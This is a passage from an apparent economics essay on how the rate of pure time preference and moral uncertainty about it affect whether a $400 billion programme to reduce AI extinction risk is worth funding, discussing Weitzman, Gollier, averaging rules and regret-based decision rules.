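At 1 percent, M is 3.21 and 1 − e^(−0.8) is 0.551, so the elasticity is 1 − 3.21 × 0.551 = −0.77. It is −0.97 at 0.1 percent and −0.46 at 3 percent. The value of the whole future, 1/δ, has an elasticity of −1 at every rate. The present generation's stake also falls as the rate rises, which offsets about 3 percent of that effect at 0.1 percent and more than half of it at 3 percent.

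Larger changes in δ show the same pattern. Lowering δ from 3 to 1 percent doubles M. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 percent multiplies M by 8, and lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 percent multiplies M by almost 10, to 251. The break-even probability falls by the same factors. Adding a tenth of a percentage point to δ cuts M from 25.7 to 13.2 if δ starts at 0.1 percent, but only from 1.61 to 1.59 if it starts at 3 percent.

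Other extinction risks reduce this sensitivity. With a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year and a δ of 0.1 percent, raising δ by 1 percent of its value raises the total rate by only a third of 1 percent. The elasticities become −0.31, −0.61 and −0.42, so M is most sensitive at the middle rate. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 percent raises M only from 9.0 to 12.6.

### The rate compared with the other unknowns

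Let f be the share of the AI risk that a programme removes and p the risk without the programme. The benefit per dollar is f × p × M × N × v / C, so doubling f, p or M doubles the benefit. The table compares the ranges of the inputs, using figures from earlier sections.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, for δ from 3 to 0.1 percent | 1.6 | 25.7 | 16 |
| AI risk without the programme | 1% | 25% | 25 |
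| Share of the risk that $400 billion removes | 0.5% | 27% | 57 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $16.5 million | 2.4 |

The low figures for the risk and the share removed are Jones's assumptions. The 25 percent is the top of Amodei's range, which covers any AI catastrophe. The 27 percent is Shulman and Thornley's preferred guess for a programme that also covers nuclear war and pandemics, so it is probably too high for AI alone. The ranges for the risk and the share removed could easily be wider. The range for M also depends on which values of δ are included, and including 0.01 percent would widen it from 16-fold to 156-fold.

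The rate of pure time preference, δ, affects whether the $400 billion programme is worth funding only if the programme cuts the risk by between 1 in 13,700 and 1 in 218,000. On Jones's assumptions the cut is 1 in 21,000, which is enough at a rate of 1 percent but not at 3 percent. If the risk is 10 percent and the programme removes the same share of it, the cut is 1 in 2,100. The programme is then worth funding even if only present people count, so δ does not affect the decision.

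### Averaging over rates

Suppose a government gives equal credence (degree of belief) to rates of 0.1, 1 and 3 percent. The average M is (25.7 + 3.2 + 1.6)/3, or 10.2, which is what a single rate of about 0.26 percent would give. The average rate, 1.4 percent, gives an M of only 2.6.

With an M of 10.2, the $400 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 1 in 86,000. But the average of the three break-even probabilities is 1 in 26,000, which is more than three times as large. They differ because the break-even probability depends on 1/M, and averaging 1/M gives a different result from averaging M and then taking the inverse.

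A programme that cuts the risk by 1 in 50,000 saves $68 billion worth of present lives. Multiplying by M gives a benefit of about $1,750 billion at 0.1 percent, $220 billion at 1 percent and $110 billion at 3 percent. The benefit is less than the cost at 1 and 3 percent, but the average benefit across the three rates is $690 billion, well above the cost. A government that maximises expected benefit should therefore average M before calculating the break-even probability.

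That conclusion assumes that saving a present life is worth the same at every δ, so that δ changes only how much the future adds. A government could instead treat the whole future as equally valuable at every δ and let the importance of $400 billion vary. At a low rate, the money would then be a tiny fraction of what is at stake. Averaging the costs on this scale gives exactly 1 in 26,000, so choosing the order of averaging amounts to choosing a unit. A third possible unit is a year of present welfare, for which dividing the average value of the future in world-years by the average stake of the present generation gives a multiplier of 12.5.

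| How the government combines the three rates | Effective M | Break-even cut |
|---|---|---|
| Average the rates | 2.6 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Average the break-even probabilities | 3.1 | 1 in 26,000 |
| Average M | 10.2 | 1 in 86,000 |
| Average world-years, then divide | 12.5 | 1 in 106,000 |

A small credence in a very low rate can account for most of the average. If a government is 99 percent sure that δ is 3 percent and gives 1 percent credence to 0.01 percent, the average M is 0.99 × 1.6 + 0.01 × 251 = 4.1, compared with 1.6 at 3 percent alone. About three-fifths of that average comes from the 0.01 percent rate. Any credence in a rate of exactly zero makes the average infinite, unless other risks limit the future.

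Even if a rate of exactly zero is ruled out, the average M can be infinite, as it is when every rate between 0 and 3 percent is equally likely. The average grows slowly as lower rates are included. It is 3.7 if the lowest allowed rate is 0.1 percent, 5.5 at 0.01 percent and 7.4 at 0.001 percent. Weitzman (2009), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, thinks the right pure rate lies somewhere between zero and very roughly 1 percent and adds that "nobody really knows". He assumes that the likelihood of a rate near zero is proportional to the rate, which gives a steady future a finite average value. His result is infinite only because the climate damage in his model can keep growing.

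Weitzman also warns that imposing a minimum rate, such as 0.1 percent, removes the infinity but leaves a large number that depends on the minimum. With 1 percent credence in the minimum rate, that rate adds 0.26 to M if it is set at 0.1 percent, 2.5 at 0.01 percent and 25 at 0.001 percent.

### Why the lowest rate governs the far future

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, first made the argument for averaging about interest rates:

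1. If the rate turns out to be r, a dollar in t years is worth e^(−rt) today.
2. Nobody knows r yet, so the dollar is worth the average of e^(−rt) over the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities.
3. This average shrinks each year at a weighted average of the possible rates. The weight on each rate is its probability times e^(−rt).
4. Compared with the weight on the lowest rate, the weight on any higher rate shrinks exponentially and approaches zero.
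5. So in the far future, the average shrinks at the lowest possible rate.

High rates lose their influence because they make distant dollars almost worthless, so they contribute almost nothing to the average. The same applies to δ. With equal credence in the three pure rates, welfare in 200 years has an average weight of 0.32, and 86 percent of that comes from the 0.1 percent rate.

Weitzman wanted to explain why ordinary discounting feels wrong over centuries. At a constant 3 percent, a disaster four centuries away counts a twentieth as much as the same disaster three centuries away, yet hardly anyone cares much about the extra century. Averaging over the three rates makes the later disaster count 87 percent as much as the earlier one.

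### Gollier's opposite result

Gollier (2003), in *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy*, reached the reverse conclusion with an equally simple calculation. A project earns a certain 1 percent a year, while other investments will earn either 5 percent or nothing, with equal probability. After 200 years, a dollar in the project has become about $7, and a dollar invested elsewhere has become either $1 or about $17,000. The average for the other investments is about $8,600, nearly 1,200 times what the project pays. (Gollier prints a ratio of 2,363, which compares the project with the good outcome alone.)

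On this reasoning, a project must beat the average future value of the alternative. The highest possible rate increasingly dominates that average, so the discount rate rises with time. Weitzman's rule averages present values instead, and it easily accepts the same project. Depending on the rate, a dollar in 200 years is worth either a full dollar today or almost nothing. The average is about 50 cents, so a little over $7 is worth about $3.66.

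The next table applies both rules to rates of 0.1, 1 and 3 percent, each with equal probability. Each entry is the constant yearly rate that would discount a benefit at that date by the same amount as the rule does.

| Years from now | Weitzman's rule | Gollier's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.04% | 1.75% |
| 100 | 0.82% | 2.08% |
| 200 | 0.57% | 2.46% |
| 500 | 0.32% | 2.78% |
| 1,000 | 0.21% | 2.89% |

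Gollier thought both rules were arbitrary because neither depends on what people prefer. His rule leaves future people to bear the risk, since they get whatever the investments earn. Weitzman's rule puts the risk on present people, who must invest however much it takes to deliver a fixed sum later.

Six years later they wrote a paper together. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?*, weight each outcome by how much good a dollar does in it:

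1. A project is worthwhile if its payoff, valued by what a dollar does for people at that date, is on average worth at least its cost, valued by what a dollar does now.
2. People who save optimally are indifferent between spending a dollar now and investing it, whatever the interest rate turns out to be.
3. That indifference lets the analyst convert everything into today's dollars, as Weitzman does, or into future dollars, as Gollier does.
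4. Both conversions then give the same discount rate, which falls over time to the lowest possible rate.

In Gollier's example, future people are about 17,000 times richer in the good outcome than in the bad one. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, a dollar does them one 17,000th as much good in the good outcome, so the $17,000 payoff there counts about as much as the $1 payoff in the bad outcome. After this adjustment, the project needs to pay only $2 in 200 years, the same sum that Weitzman's rule requires.

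Greaves finds widespread agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, but disagreement about why and under what conditions. Buchholz (2014), in *Discounting in an Uncertain World*, is less convinced that economists agree and calls the adjustment of the probabilities in the joint paper rather ad hoc. In his view, the two rules answer different questions. Suppose a euro invested today turns into either 1,000 euros or a tenth of a cent, with equal probability. Getting one euro back on average requires investing only about 0.2 cents. Guaranteeing one euro requires a tenth of a cent if the investment does well and 1,000 euros if it does badly, an average of about 500 euros. Gollier (2014), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, shows that no preference in the standard framework supports Weitzman's rule in general, although Britain, France and Norway use it for long-term projects.

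Neither Gollier's result nor the joint resolution carries over directly to δ, because the dispute is about capital and nobody can invest welfare. The closest parallel is the choice of unit for comparing values across rates. The lowest rate dominates, as in Weitzman's rule, if a present life has the same value at every δ, and the highest dominates if the whole future does. A government with 99 percent credence in a rate of 0.01 percent and 1 percent credence in 3 percent would use a multiplier of 248 if it held the value of a present life fixed and 98 if it held the value of the whole future fixed.

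### Uncertainty about facts and about values

A government's uncertainty about the hazard rate, h, is factual, like its uncertainty about the weather, but its uncertainty about δ is moral, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much later welfare counts.

Weitzman's argument applies most cleanly to h. *The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that the yearly risk of catastrophe will eventually settle at 1 in 10,000 and calculates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years. A commenter objected that this estimate requires near-certainty that civilisation will never reach a much safer state. If there is a 1 percent chance that the risk settles at one in a million instead, that chance adds about 8,000 years to humanity's life expectancy. As with the time of perils, a positive δ makes the disagreement nearly irrelevant.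 With δ at 0.1 percent, the future after the risk has settled is worth 909 world-years if the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and 999 if it is one in a million.

The passing of time also gives evidence about h but not about δ. If humanity survives for 200 years, a high hazard rate becomes less plausible, and a government in 2226 will discount for extinction at the lower rate that today's government expected it to use. Moral uncertainty about δ doesn't shrink this way. With equal credence in the three pure rates, today's government would give up as much as 83 units of welfare in 2226 to provide 100 units in 2326, but a government in 2226 with the same credences would give up only 44. Greaves notes that such foreseeable reversals are a general problem with declining discount rates, because today's planner must decide how to deal with successors who will want to undo the plan.

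The same distinction determines how to use survey answers. If the 180 economists who gave Drupp's team a pure rate were all estimating one fact, their errors would partly cancel out, and the uncertainty about the average would be about a thirteenth (1/√180) as wide as the spread of their answers. The government could then use their mean. If their answers are different moral views, the spread doesn't shrink however many people answer, and the many answers of zero make the average multiplier infinite.

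Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, applied the second approach to 79,273 people in 76 countries. They estimated δ and η for each person and used those values to calculate the damage from an extra tonne of carbon. The average was $31, about 5.6 times the figure for a person with average values. The median was $7, and 77 percent of people had a figure below the average. These numbers are rough because the survey asked about private choices over a single year, and Dong and colleagues used economists' answers to Drupp's survey to convert those choices into views about public policy. The skew is still what Weitzman's argument predicts.

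### Letting the most extreme view decide

Averaging M treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, and many people object that this lets the most extreme view determine the result. Giving 1-in-1,000 credence to a pure rate of 0.0001 percent adds 25 to M, about as much as being certain of Stern's 0.1 percent. Someone could always raise M further by proposing an even lower rate, even if very few people believed in it.

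One reply is that large stakes justify acting on small probabilities, as when people buy fire insurance although their houses will almost certainly never burn down. But insurers can estimate the risk of fire from past fires, and no comparable record shows whether 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable credence for a moral view. A government that accepted this reply would have to base its policy on numbers it had more or less made up.

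Dong and colleagues defend what they call a "dictatorship of the patient" in the very long run. People with high discount rates care very little about the distant future, so they lose little when others decide about it, and their views still count fully in the short run. This defence works less well for AI safety than for a choice between two distant benefits, because people alive today would pay for the safety programme. At a rate of 3 percent, the programme that cuts the risk by 1 in 50,000 costs $290 billion more than it is worth, and people who discount at that rate would feel the whole loss now.

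Background extinction risk limits the influence of low rates in a less controversial way. With h at 0.2 percent a year, even a pure rate of zero gives a multiplier of only 13.2, so 1 percent credence in it adds just 0.13 to M. But the limit works only if the government is sure of h. If there is a 1 percent chance that h is one in a million a year, that chance combined with 1 percent credence in a zero rate adds 2.5 to M.

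According to Greaves, most philosophers who reject averaging across moral views think either that moral uncertainty should not affect what we do or that we should act on the most likely view. She knows of no detailed attempt to apply averaging to δ. Kenneth Arrow and his co-authors wrote in 2014 that moral and factual uncertainty need different approaches, but she notes that they neither argued for this nor proposed an alternative.

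A government that acts on the most likely view would use a multiplier of 1.6 if it were 99 percent sure that the rate is 3 percent, and the unlikely rates could no longer dominate the result. But the rule yields no multiplier when three rates are equally likely. If the government assigns 40 percent credence to a rate of 0.1 percent and 30 percent to each of the other two, the rule yields a multiplier of 25.7, although the government thinks the rate is probably at least 1 percent. The multiplier also depends on how the government groups the rates, because combining 1 and 3 percent into one "high" view would make that view the most likely.

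Greaves also lists rules for people who don't trust their probabilities at all. One of them minimises the largest possible regret. Funding a $400 billion programme that cuts the risk by 1 in 50,000 wastes at most $290 billion, if δ is 3 percent. Rejecting it forgoes a net gain of about $1,350 billion if δ is 0.1 percent, so this rule favours funding. The rule requires a cut of only 1 in 116,000, which is less demanding than averaging M. A cautious government could instead judge the programme by its worst result, at a δ of 3 percent, and would then require a cut of 1 in 13,700. Neither rule uses probabilities, so a rate that the government considers almost impossible counts as much as any other.

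A government could also divide its budget among the views in proportion to its credence in each. A view with 1 percent credence would get 1 percent of the money, however high the stakes would be if it were true. With equal credence in the three rates, $133 billion would go to the programme that cuts the risk by 1 in 50,000, which is preferred only at the lowest rate. But a third of the money may achieve less than a third of the risk reduction. For example, half a network for detecting new pathogens might miss a dangerous one.
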